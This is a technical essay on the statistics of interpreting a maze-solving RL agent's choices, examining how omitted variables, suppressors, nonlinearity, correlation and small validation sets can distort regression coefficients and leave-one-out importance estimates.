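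In logistic regression, omitting a feature can distort the coefficients of the other features even if it is uncorrelated with them. Suppose the log-odds of reaching the cheese are *x* + *u*, where *u* is an unrecorded feature. Whatever the value of *x*, *u* is +2 in half the mazes and −2 in the rest. In any one maze, raising *x* from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the log-odds. Across all the mazes, it raises the share of successes from 50% to 61%, an increase of only 0.45 in log-odds. This kind of omission shrinks a coefficient but does not change its sign.

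### Including a feature in the wrong form

Controlling for a feature removes its influence only if the regression models that influence correctly. Mini and colleagues report that straight-line distance to the cheese helps to predict the outcome even after they control for path distance. They infer that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. But their regression assumes that each extra step along the path changes the log-odds by the same amount. If the tenth step matters less than the second, straight-line distance could help to predict the outcome by accounting for that difference.

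For example, suppose an agent's inclination to go to the cheese falls linearly with the square root of path distance and does not depend on straight-line distance. Path distances of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are equally common. Straight-line distance is the square root of path distance plus random variation, which gives the two distances a correlation of 0.886. A linear regression on both distances gives path distance a standardised coefficient of −1.19 and straight-line distance one of −0.22. The straight-line coefficient would remain with more data, but it would disappear if the regression used the square root of path distance instead. An artefact of this size might explain part of the straight-line result in the real mazes. A simple check would be to run a regression with a more flexible formula for path distance.

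### Controlling for more

Controlling for more features can reduce confounding, but each added control can make the estimates less precise. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, examine this trade-off when estimating how one attribute of a text, such as humour, affects its readers. When researchers assign texts to readers at random, differences among the readers cannot confound the estimate. All the confounding then comes from the rest of the text, much as it comes from the rest of the image for the maze agent. For instance, humorous film scripts also tend to be more optimistic.

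In one test, Lin and colleagues generated artificial "helpful" votes for Amazon reviews from ten categories of words, so they knew each category's true effect. They then estimated the effect of one category while controlling for two to nine of the others. The estimates became more accurate as they added controls. However, a very detailed description of the rest of a text can almost determine whether the text has the attribute being studied, which leaves few similar texts that differ in that attribute. This is the same problem as collinearity, but it does not depend on a linear model.

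They also calculate how much an omission could matter. If τ is the estimated effect, its error from omitted parts of the text is at most

$$\sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome, and ν grows as similar texts with and without the attribute become scarcer. *C*<sub>Y</sub> and *C*<sub>D</sub> measure how much the omitted material would improve predictions of the outcome and of the attribute. Omissions cannot have reversed the sign of the estimate as long as *C*<sub>Y</sub>*C*<sub>D</sub> is less than |τ|/σν.

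*C*<sub>Y</sub> and *C*<sub>D</sub> are unknown for unmeasured material, so Lin and colleagues estimate plausible values by removing information they do have. They applied this method to Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs. Even after they masked the drugs' names and words about weight, under the bound omissions could not reverse the estimate's sign. But the 95% confidence interval still included zero, so the estimate was too imprecise to show the direction of the effect.

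### Suppressor variables

A feature can also earn a large coefficient by correcting another feature. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Suppose a regression predicts a signal *s* from two features, *x*₁ = *s* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, where *d* is a disturbance unrelated to *s*. The best predictor is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *s* exactly. The two features therefore get weights of equal size, although *x*₂, called a suppressor, contains no information about *s*. If *s* and *d* vary equally, *x*₁ alone explains half the variation in *s*, *x*₂ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it.

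*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women and is diagnosed from the level of a substance in the body. The normal level differs between the sexes, so a good diagnostic model uses the patient's sex to correct the reading. A doctor who saw the model's large weight on sex might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

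A regression can give a large weight to a feature unrelated to the target, even if that feature only partly corrects for the noise in an informative one. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the best possible classifier for two features with correlated noise, only one of which is related to the target. If the noise is equally strong in both features and has a correlation of *c*, the weight on the unrelated feature is −*c* times the weight on the informative one, so at a correlation of 0.8 it is four-fifths as large in magnitude.

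The mazes contain distances related in this way. Because a maze has no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so its length is the path distance from the decision square to the cheese plus the path distance from the decision square to the corner. Suppose an agent responds only to the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and a researcher measures the other two distances instead. The regression will subtract one from the other, and it will seem that the agent favours the cheese more when the corner is far from the decision square. But moving the corner farther from that square without moving the cheese would not change the agent's choice.

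The same sum affects how to read the real regressions. When Grietzer added the path distance from the cheese to the corner to the three main distances, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%. The added distance had a positive coefficient, although its coefficient was negative when it was the only feature. Grietzer declines to interpret such coefficients, partly because they correspond to no intuitive mechanism, but this one may have one. The regression already included the path distance from the decision square to the cheese. With that held fixed, the cheese can be farther from the corner by path only if the decision square is too. The positive coefficient could therefore mean that the agent is more likely to choose the cheese when the corner is a longer walk from the decision square. On its own, the path distance from the decision square to the corner predicted no better than guessing, but that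 doesn't rule out this reading, because a suppressor would also do no better than guessing on its own.

A weight shows how a formula combines its features, and its meaning depends on how those features are related. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that weights that cancel noise in correlated features would combine separate evidence if the features were independent. They argue that many popular methods for explaining models mislead by assigning importance to suppressors.

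Their argument applies only partly to a network's decisions. This literature interprets the weights of models that predict a fact about the world, such as whether a patient has a disease. A behavioural regression instead predicts the network's own output, using weights in the researcher's formula. The warning still applies to that formula, because a feature can get a large coefficient by correcting for a poor measurement of what the network responds to, even if the network does not use the feature.

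The network may also have learned to make such a correction. A network that judges the brightness of the cheese relative to the whole image uses overall brightness, even if overall brightness is statistically unrelated to its decisions. Brightening everything except the cheese would change its behaviour, so a large regression coefficient for overall brightness would correctly reflect its influence. Brightening the whole image equally would not change the network's behaviour, because the effects of cheese brightness and overall brightness would cancel. Haufe and colleagues use a similar cancellation to question what it means for a model to "use a feature". Whether a model counts as using a feature depends on whether the other features stay fixed or change as they normally would.

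The Pattern method, one remedy from this literature, would therefore give the wrong answer about influence, because it replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the prediction. For the predictor *x*₁ − *x*₂, it gives the suppressor *x*₂ a score of zero. That is correct if the question is which features are related to the disease, but wrong for influence, because changing *x*₂ alone changes the output. In Janzing and colleagues' example of two inputs that are always equal, the method would give both the same score, although the algorithm ignores one of them.

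Because the regression predicts the agent's decision, the researcher can also edit the maze and run the network again to see whether the decision changes. Editing a patient's record cannot reveal what causes a disease, because it cannot change whether the patient has it.

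## Sign, stability and size of a coefficient

Mini and colleagues ask readers not to rely on the sizes of the maze coefficients, which they call "contingent and unreliable metrics". They consider a coefficient's sign and stability better correlational evidence that a feature affects the agent's decisions. They are right about sizes, but a stable sign is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it can still be wrong.

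The next table compares four regressions on the 5×5 network, from the paper and Peli Grietzer's post. A dash means the feature was not in the regression.

| Feature | Three features | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | −2.181 | −2.652 | −2.522 |
| Path distance, decision square to cheese | −0.577 | −1.211 | −0.911 | −1.200 |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | −0.516 | −0.515 | −0.419 | −0.523 |
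| Path distance, cheese to top-right square | – | +1.099 | +0.038 | +1.142 |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to 5×5 region | – | – | +1.239 | – |
| Straight-line distance, cheese to 5×5 region | – | – | – | +0.282 |
| Path distance, cheese to 5×5 region | – | – | – | −0.003 |
| *Held-out accuracy* | *82.4%* | *84.1%* | *84.5%* | *84.1%* |

The three features of the main analysis have negative coefficients in every column, but two of the three roughly double in size from one column to another. The −0.523 in the last column comes from the post. The paper has +0.523, which is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's text lists this feature among the three whose signs never flipped, and all the other numbers in the two versions agree.

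### What the size depends on

A coefficient's size depends on the unit of its feature. The team must have rescaled the distances in the maze regression, most likely to standard deviations. If the coefficients were per square, the agent's log-odds of reaching cheese ten squares from the corner, ten steps from the decision square and seven squares from that square in a straight line would be about −22, or odds of one in four billion. The agent reaches the cheese in 71.4% of mazes.

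A coefficient per standard deviation depends on the choice of mazes as well as on the agent. Suppose each extra step lowers the log-odds by 0.1. If path distance has a standard deviation of 6 steps, its coefficient is −0.6. In a set of larger mazes with a standard deviation of 12 steps, the same agent has a coefficient of −1.2.

The size also depends on which other features are in the regression. Adding the path distance from the cheese to the corner moved the path coefficient from −0.577 to −1.211. This added distance is the sum of the distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner. With that sum fixed, each extra step from the decision square to the cheese means one step fewer to the corner. The new coefficient therefore describes what happens when the cheese gets farther away and the corner gets nearer, which should turn the agent away from the cheese more strongly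 than a more distant cheese alone.

The two regressions may even agree about the effect of the first change. If the cheese-to-corner paths vary one and a half times as much as the paths from the decision square to the cheese, lengthening only the path to the cheese changes the log-odds in the larger regression by

$$-1.211 + \frac{1.099}{1.5} \approx -0.48$$

per standard deviation, which is close to −0.577. The ratio of 1.5 is only an illustration, but it shows how a coefficient can double without any disagreement about the agent.

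In logistic regression, as the previous section mentioned, leaving out even an uncorrelated feature shrinks the other coefficients. To see why, let *x* and *z* be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and let the log-odds of reaching the cheese be

$$2x + 4z - 3$$

A researcher who records both *x* and *z* gets the right coefficient for *x*, which is 2, but one who doesn't record *z* sees only the averages in the last column below.

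| | *z* = 0 | *z* = 1 | Average over *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability when *x* = 0 | 4.7% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Probability when *x* = 1 | 26.9% | 95.3% | 61.1% |
| Difference in probability (points) | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Difference in log-odds | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |

The coefficient falls from 2 to about 0.90 without any confounding, since *z* is unrelated to *x*. A given difference in probability corresponds to a larger difference in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Averaging over *z* moves the probabilities towards 50%, so the same 22-point difference corresponds to a smaller difference in log-odds. The average change in probability is the same with or without *z*, so it is safer to compare between regressions.

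For the same reason, an agent that acts more randomly will have smaller coefficients, even if it weighs the features in the same proportions. But this effect probably explains little of the change in the maze table. A stretched scale would enlarge all the coefficients, whereas the coefficient on straight-line distance to the cheese stayed at about −0.52 when the path coefficient doubled.

Finally, the L1 penalty directly affects the sizes of the coefficients. If two features were exact copies with a total weight of −2, the weights (−2, 0) and (−1, −1) would fit equally well and have the same penalty. The distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the 5×5 region are nearly copies, so the way the regression divides the weight between them depends on small chance variations in the data. The penalty can also set the coefficient of a feature with a real but small influence to exactly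 zero. A penalty of fixed strength does this more often in small datasets, because the improvement in fit from including the feature is summed over fewer mazes.

### Why a sign can survive a wrong formula

Rescaling a feature, stretching the log-odds or making the agent noisier changes a coefficient's size but not its sign. There is also a theorem in favour of signs. Logistic regression assumes a particular S-shaped curve between the weighted sum of the features and the probability of reaching the cheese. The real curve could have any shape:

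$$P(\text{cheese}) = g(\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2)$$

*Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) showed that a regression with the wrong curve can still recover the β's up to a common multiplier. If the true values are −1 and −2, it might give −0.3 and −0.6. If *g* is a rising function, the multiplier is positive, so all the signs are right. The idea goes back to David Brillinger, who studied ordinary linear regression in this setting in the early 1980s.

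The reason is easiest to see for a linear regression on two uncorrelated features with equal spread. The agent's choice depends only on *w*, a weighted sum of the features, and *v* is the combination of features at right angles to *w*. If the average of *v* is zero at every value of *w*, then *v* is uncorrelated with the choice and the regression gives it no weight. The regression's coefficients for the two features are therefore in the same proportions as the agent's weights. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) extends this argument to correlated features by first transforming them into uncorrelated ones.

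Li and Duan's theorem has several conditions:

- The choice depends on the features through a single weighted sum. An agent that attends to path distance only when the cheese is near the corner breaks this condition.
- The quantity that the regression minimises is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and has a proper minimum. Ordinary logistic regression normally meets this condition.
- The average of any other weighted sum of the features changes linearly with the one that drives the choice. This holds for normally distributed features and for any others whose joint distribution is elliptical.

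The curve must also have an overall direction. According to *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (2016), normally distributed features allow recovery however curved *g* is, as long as *g* is correlated with the weighted sum. If *g* is symmetric around the average, the estimated coefficients shrink to zero. An agent that went to the cheese only at intermediate distances could therefore seem indifferent to distance.

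Maze distances do not meet the elliptical condition. A path can be much longer than the straight line between its ends but never shorter, so a plot of the two distances fills a wedge. Path distances are also whole numbers, and *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) points out that data with discrete features may not determine the ratios between the weights, because different weights combined with different curves can give the same probabilities.

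The theorem also doesn't help when a feature is missing. For a yes-or-no outcome and normally distributed features, *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) derives the coefficients of a regression that uses the wrong curve and also leaves features out. They are the coefficients that the omitted-variable formula gives for a linear model, all multiplied by the same number, so any sign that the omission reversed stays reversed.

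Psychologists have a practical argument for caring more about a coefficient's sign than its size. In *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974), Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gave predictors random weights with the correct signs, and the formulas still predicted outcomes better on average than human judges did. This works partly because the predictors are correlated. For example, the path and straight-line distances to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. If both are standardised, a formula that weights them 1 and 3 and one that weights them 3 and 1 give scores with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 if the distances were uncorrelated.

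Very different weights give nearly the same predictions, which is a good reason to distrust the sizes of coefficients. But a formula that predicts well can still have a wrong sign. With the same two distances, a formula with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 has a correlation of 0.90 with one that weights both equally.

### How a mild curve can reverse a sign

The political scientist Christopher Achen argues in *Let's Put Garbage-Can Regressions and Garbage-Can Probits Where They Belong* (2005) that even mild nonlinearity in one variable can reverse the sign of another variable's coefficient in a linear regression. He also argues that including a long list of linear controls does not reliably remove the effects of the controlled variables.

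The example of curvature in the previous section needs only a small change to show this. There, the agent responded only to the square root of path distance, but a linear regression gave straight-line distance a false coefficient of −0.22. Now suppose the agent slightly prefers cheese that is distant in a straight line, with a true effect of +0.15 per standard deviation. The regression's coefficient becomes

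$$-0.22 + 0.15 = -0.07$$

This is the wrong sign, even though the curve is mild. Path distance and its square root have a correlation of 0.98 over the path lengths in that example. Li and Duan's theorem doesn't prevent the mistake, because average straight-line distance rises with the square root of path distance rather than linearly.

The artefact is about a fifth as large as the coefficient on path distance, which was −1.19. If the inclination fell with the logarithm of path distance instead, the artefact would be about half as large as the path-distance coefficient. In the real three-feature regression, the coefficient on straight-line distance is nine-tenths as large as the one on path distance. If the real distances are related in a similar way, curvature would have to be stronger than in either example to produce the whole straight-line coefficient.

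Schrodt (2010), in *Seven Deadly Sins of Contemporary Quantitative Political Analysis*, complains that regressions with correlated variables quite often give a coefficient the opposite sign from the variable's direct effect. He endorses Achen's "Rule of Three", which limits a regression to three explanatory variables because nobody can carefully check the assumptions for more. The main maze regression is within this limit, but its coefficients could still have reversed signs, because the rule only makes the checking feasible and the reversal described above needs just two variables.

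### What repetition can reveal

Mini and colleagues tested stability by repeating the regression in four ways. Each way can expose a different mistake.

| What changes | Mistake that a change of sign can expose |
|---|---|
| The random split of the same mazes | A coefficient too imprecise to have a reliable sign |
| The mazes | A pattern peculiar to the first sample |
| The network | A pattern peculiar to one training run |
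| The other features in the regression | A sign that depends on what the regression holds fixed |

The team fitted the six-feature regression on 2,000 random splits. This sounds like a great deal of evidence, but every split uses 80% of the same mazes, so the results differ less than results from fresh samples would. For an ordinary regression, the spread of a coefficient across such splits is approximately

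$$\text{SE}\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.8}-1} = 0.5\,\text{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error from all the mazes. A coefficient two standard errors from zero is therefore four of these smaller spreads from zero, and would change sign about once in 30,000 splits. But chance alone puts the coefficient of an irrelevant feature at least that far from zero in about one dataset in twenty. A sign that survives 2,000 splits has thus passed roughly the usual test of statistical significance, once.

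The two coefficients on distance to the cheese are −0.577 and −0.516. If the features are standardised, the accuracy of the three-feature regression implies standard errors of about 0.1 or a little less, so both coefficients are at least five standard errors from zero. In the six-feature regression, the coefficient on the distance from the cheese to the 5×5 region is +0.282, with a standard error of around 0.4 because this distance is nearly a copy of another feature. The coefficient should change sign in about one split in ten.

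New mazes provide a fairer test than new splits because they can reveal accidents that all the splits share. If a small cluster of outlier mazes produces a coefficient, every training set will contain most of that cluster. In economics, *Determinants of Long-term Growth* (Sturm and de Haan, 2005) found that using methods less sensitive to outliers changed which variables seemed to affect countries' growth.

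Grietzer repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs and found the same pattern of signs. The one surprise was that straight-line distance to the cheese no longer improved the three-feature regression's accuracy. The post gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that feature, and says Turner would no longer make the feature's influence a headline result.

The team also fitted the three-feature regression to thirteen of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the first two networks, which did not pursue cheese outside the 5×5 region.

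| Training region for the cheese | Path distance, decision square to cheese | Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | Straight-line distance, cheese to corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
| 4×4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5×5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6×6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7×7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8×8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
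| 9×9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10×10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11×11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12×12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13×13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
| 14×14 | −0.743 | +0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15×15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

Path distance to the cheese and the cheese's distance to the corner have negative coefficients in all thirteen networks. The coefficient of straight-line distance to the cheese is negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in the 14×14 network. Mini and colleagues describe the signs as "somewhat stable", which is fair for the three features together but understates how much they differ in stability.

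The path coefficients range in size from 0.276 to 1.606, but sampling error could account for most of this variation, so it doesn't show that the networks differ much. With 550 mazes, the standard error of a path coefficient is roughly 0.3, if the other networks are about as predictable as the 5×5 one, and the thirteen estimates have a standard deviation of 0.34. The positive coefficient of 0.150 is only about half a standard error from zero.

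The 5×5 row is for the same network as the main study, so the coefficient sizes can be compared directly. In the main regression, path distance to the cheese had a slightly larger coefficient than straight-line distance (0.577 against 0.516, ignoring signs). In the smaller sample, the coefficient for path distance was less than half the one for straight-line distance (0.348 against 0.745). Yet if the distances are standardised, the two pairs of weights give scores with a correlation of 0.995. Ranking the features by coefficient size would therefore give opposite results for the same agent, even though the two sets of predictions are almost identical.

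Agreement among networks on a coefficient's sign is good evidence that the sign is not an accident of one training run. But the networks share an architecture and a training method, and the test mazes all come from the same generator. An unmeasured feature that correlates with path distance in one set of mazes will therefore correlate with it in the others. If all thirteen networks respond to path distance in a similar nonlinear way, fitting a straight line can produce the same error in every network's regression.

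### Changing the other features

The checks with splits, new mazes and new networks all used the same regression formula. To test whether the signs depended on that formula, the team also fitted regressions on 200 random subsets of the features. The paper reports that the coefficients of the three main features never changed sign. Grietzer's post reports no changes for the two distances to the cheese, but "a few sign flips" for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

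According to the paper, the subsets came from the six predictive features. Six features have only 63 non-empty subsets, and each feature appears in 32 of them, so the 200 regressions tested each coefficient's sign in at most 32 different combinations. The post refers only to "our variables". If it used all eleven candidates, there were 2,047 possible subsets, which might explain the extra sign changes, but neither the paper nor the post settles this.

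A few changes in the sign of this feature's coefficient would not be alarming, because some subsets contain both the distance to the corner square and the distance to the 5×5 region. These two features are nearly identical, so one can easily get a positive coefficient while the other gets a larger negative one, even if the agent strongly prefers cheese near the corner.

Economists have argued for decades about how much a few sign changes should count. In the 1980s, Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis, which Ross Levine and David Renelt later applied to research on why some countries grow faster than others. As Sala-i-Martin (1997) describes it in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, the researcher chooses a variable to test and runs a regression with every permitted combination of other variables. For each regression, the researcher calculates the variable's coefficient minus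 two standard errors and the coefficient plus two standard errors. The lowest value across all the regressions is the lower bound, and the highest is the upper bound. If zero lies between the bounds, the variable is not robust.

A variable fails the test if even one regression is unfavourable. Sala-i-Martin tested 59 variables, running 30,856 regressions for each, and 58 failed. The exception was the Confucian share of the population, which mostly distinguished a few fast-growing East Asian economies from the rest. The test does not distinguish between failed variables that were statistically significant in 99% of their regressions and those that were significant in fewer than 1%.

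Sala-i-Martin proposed looking at the whole distribution of estimates, giving more weight to regressions that fitted better. A variable passed if at least 95% of that distribution was on one side of zero, and 21 of the 59 variables did.

Hoover and Perez (2004), in *Truth and Robustness in Cross-country Growth Regressions*, tested both methods on simulated data, where they knew which variables mattered. Levine and Renelt's version rarely accepted an irrelevant variable but also missed most of the relevant ones. Sala-i-Martin's found the relevant variables but also accepted too many irrelevant ones. A third approach did better on both counts. It starts with one regression that contains every candidate variable, then removes variables step by step while testing what remains. Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, reached similar conclusions with an automated version of that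 approach, which took them less than 15 minutes.

The maze team's informal test falls between the two rules. If the post is right about the sign changes, a strict extreme bounds test would reject the cheese's distance to the corner, which the team called the strongest factor in its original post. A rule based on the share of regressions would probably keep it. But none of these methods can find a feature missing from the list of candidates. Hoover and Perez's simulations included the true variables among the candidates, but the maze agent might respond to something that none of the eleven distances captures.

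Economists also look at how much a coefficient moves when they add controls. If new controls greatly improve the fit but barely move the coefficient, many take this as a sign that the missing variables would not move it much either. Oster (2013) developed this idea into a formal method in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*. The method measures how strongly the missing variables would have to be related to the feature, relative to the observed controls, to reduce the feature's effect to zero.

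Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found that missing variables can sometimes reverse the sign of an effect more easily than they can make it exactly zero. As their assumed strength increases, the set of effects compatible with the data can jump from positive to negative values without including zero. In a reanalysis of a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, missing variables had to be 32 times as strong as the observed controls to make the effect zero, but only 0.586 times as strong to reverse it. Unless the researcher also limits how large the bias can be, missing variables as strong as the observed controls are always enough to allow a reversal.

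When Grietzer added a fourth feature to the maze regressions, accuracy rose by 1.7 points and the coefficient on straight-line distance to the cheese moved from −0.516 to −0.515. This stability is reassuring by the economists' informal rule, but Masten and Poirier's result is a reason not to assume that it protects against a change of sign.

### The feature with the unexpected sign

The team's original analysis had a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right corner. The regression with all four features was 83.3% accurate, against a baseline of 69.1% in that sample. The fourth coefficient was +1.326, meaning the agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues had expected the opposite, because training had rewarded the agent for reaching cheese near the corner. When this distance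 was the only feature, its coefficient was negative, as expected, but leaving the distance out of the larger regression noticeably reduced accuracy.

A reader, Dan Braun, warned in a comment that the coefficients of correlated features are hard to interpret and that "even the sign may be misleading". He suggested plotting the correlations and checking whether the coefficients changed with different data. His comment prompted the reanalysis, which dropped the fourth feature as a statistical artefact. The team applied the same reasoning to the other candidates. Any fourth feature that improved accuracy had a different sign than it had alone, which the team takes as evidence that it was not a meaningful influence.

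However, a feature can change sign in this sense and still be stable. In the six-feature regression, the path distance from the cheese to the corner has a coefficient of +1.142, which is probably at least eight standard errors from zero, so it would be positive in practically every split. The feature counts as having changed sign only because its coefficient is negative when it is the only feature in the regression.

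A regression on one feature controls for nothing, so there is no reason to treat the sign it gives as the correct one. If the feature influences the agent in the opposite direction to its correlates, its sign can reverse when they are added to the regression, even though the larger regression is right. The team's test therefore favours features that influence the agent in the same direction as their correlates. It could also pass a feature with no influence if the regression never includes the correlated feature that does influence the agent.

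The fourth feature may have an effect opposite to that of the features it correlates with. When the decision square is far from the corner, the cheese may tend to be far from it too, which makes the agent less likely to go to the cheese. Once the regression accounts for the cheese's position, a distant corner may be less attractive, which makes the cheese the better option. An agent that valued both destinations and discounted later rewards would behave like this.

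The five-feature regression fits this explanation. It includes the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, which is closely related to the fourth feature and has a coefficient of +1.239. Adding it reduced the coefficient on the path distance from the cheese to the corner from +1.099 to +0.038. The two features seem to carry the same information, plausibly how far the decision square is from the corner. But the positive sign could also come from curvature, and the original post suggests that a more sophisticated model might remove the anomaly. The change of sign does not favour either explanation, so it was not a good reason to dismiss the feature.

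## Dropping a variable

To find out how much a feature adds to a regression's predictions, a researcher can remove it and see how much worse the predictions become. Statisticians call this procedure leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for a feature in a regression). It has four steps:

1. Fit the regression with all the features on training data.
2. Remove one feature and fit the regression again on the same training data.
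3. Predict the held-out outcomes with both regressions.
4. Subtract the first regression's average loss from the second's.

The loss can be any measure of how wrong the predictions are, such as the squared error. Mini and colleagues used the share of wrong predictions, so their results are drops in accuracy.

When the researcher refits the regression in the second step, the remaining coefficients change to compensate for the missing feature, so LOCO measures only what the feature adds to the others. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) calls this conditional importance and distinguishes it from marginal importance, the gain from using a feature alone instead of no features.

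In their example, the outcome is *ZW* plus noise, where *Z* and *W* are independent and vary equally around zero. A third feature, *Q*, is an imperfect copy of *Z*. None of the three helps predict the outcome on its own, because *W* raises the outcome when *Z* is positive and lowers it when *Z* is negative. Their conditional importances are 1 − ρ² for *Z*, 1 for *W* and 0 for *Q*, where ρ is the correlation between *Z* and *Q*. If ρ is 0.9, the importance of *Z* is only 0.19, although the outcome depends on *Z* as much as on *W*.

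The maze features show a similar contrast. The three-feature regression was 82.4% accurate, and the baseline was 71.4%. The next table compares how much accuracy each feature added to the baseline when used alone with how much the regression lost when Mini and colleagues dropped that feature.

| Feature | Gain when used alone (points) | Accuracy without it | Loss when dropped (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
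| Straight-line distance, cheese to corner | 5.9 | 75.9% | 6.5 |
| Path distance, decision square to cheese | 4.0 | 81.9% | 0.5 |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 4.7 | 81.7% | 0.7 |
| Both distances from decision square to cheese | 4.5 | 77.3% | 5.1 |

Dropping path distance to the cheese causes the smallest loss, although the team's hand-made maze edits give the clearest evidence that this variable has influence. The two distances to the cheese can largely replace each other, so dropping one causes little loss, but dropping both causes a loss of 5.1 points.

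### The linear case

The effect of correlation is easiest to calculate for a linear regression. Let the outcome depend on feature *x*ⱼ with coefficient βⱼ, and split the feature into the part that the other features predict and a remainder:

$$x_j = \hat{x}_j + \delta_j$$

When a researcher drops *x*ⱼ and refits, the other coefficients change so as to supply βⱼ*x̂*ⱼ. They can't supply βⱼδⱼ, because the remainder is uncorrelated with every feature still in the regression. The average squared error therefore rises by

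$$\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(\delta_j) = \beta_j^2\,s_j^2\,(1-R_j^2)$$

where *s*ⱼ² is the variance of the feature and *R*²ⱼ is the share of it that the other features predict. The last factor is the reciprocal of the variance inflation factor. At the correlation of 0.886 between the two distances to the cheese, it is 0.215. Dropping path distance thus costs only 21.5% of what it would cost if the distances were uncorrelated. A coefficient of −1 on path distance would look no more important than one of −0.46 on an uncorrelated feature.

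Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this correlation distortion. It can be severe. In the six-feature maze regression, the largest coefficient was −2.522, on the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner, but that feature had an inflation factor of 108. If the features are standardised, the formula gives

$$\frac{2.522^2}{108} \approx 0.059$$

The straight-line distance to the cheese in the three-feature regression gets almost the same value, 0.057, with a coefficient only a fifth as large.

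In the extreme case, dropping a variable doesn't make a regression's predictions any worse, however strongly the agent responds to that variable. For example, the path distance from the cheese to the corner is the sum of the other two path distances, so a linear regression on all three would predict just as well if a researcher dropped any one of them.

Dropping two features together avoids part of the problem. If both are standardised, have a correlation of *r* and are uncorrelated with the rest, the joint loss is

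$$\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2 + 2r\beta_1\beta_2$$

Dropping both distances to the cheese together gives a loss of 1.13, almost nine times the sum of the losses from dropping each separately. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding others one at a time from the most correlated with it to the least, and recording the loss from dropping the whole group at each step, though this can't show which feature in the group matters.

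### How much is half a point?

A 20% validation set contains about 1,048 mazes, so a loss of 0.5 points is about five mazes. The loss of 0.7 points is about seven, and the loss of 6.5 points for the corner distance is about 68.

If the team had tested two regressions on separate sets of 1,048 mazes, the difference between their accuracies would have had a standard error of about 1.7 points. A paired comparison on the same mazes is more precise, because the mazes that both regressions get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose the full regression alone is right in *b* mazes and the smaller one alone is right in *c* mazes. With *n* mazes in total, the difference in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

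$$\frac{b-c}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The team did not publish *b* and *c*, but the coefficients allow a rough estimate. If the features are standardised and the regression's scores are roughly normally distributed, removing path distance would change the prediction in about 4% of mazes. That might mean 22 mazes in which only the full regression is right and 17 in which only the smaller one is. The standard error would then be about 0.6 points, larger than the 0.5-point loss. If the two regressions were equally accurate, chance would split those 39 mazes at least this unevenly about half the time.

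The team averaged over ten random splits, which reduced the standard error from 0.6 to about 0.3 points. Ten separate validation sets would have reduced it to about 0.2, but the splits draw on the same mazes and use each one for validation twice on average. More splits would hardly reduce the error further, because there are no more mazes to test. The loss for path distance is therefore less than two standard errors from zero.

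Accuracy is also insensitive, because it doesn't change when a predicted probability moves but stays on the same side of one half. The logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, would change. By the previous section's estimate, both cheese-distance coefficients are at least five standard errors from zero on the same mazes, so the small loss of accuracy from dropping each distance is a poor reason to doubt that it helps to predict the outcome.

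This matters for interpreting the second batch of 10,000 runs, where Peli Grietzer found no loss from dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese. Mini and colleagues write in the paper that their conclusions held on a second dataset, but they don't mention this exception.

The failed replication should reduce confidence in the 0.7-point loss, but it is weak evidence that the feature adds nothing. Under the same rough assumptions, the published coefficients imply that dropping straight-line distance should lower accuracy by about 0.2 points, and dropping path distance by about 0.3. With a standard error of about 0.3 points, a true loss of 0.2 could easily appear as 0.7 in one batch and zero in another. Reliably distinguishing a loss that small from zero by accuracy alone would take tens of thousands of mazes.

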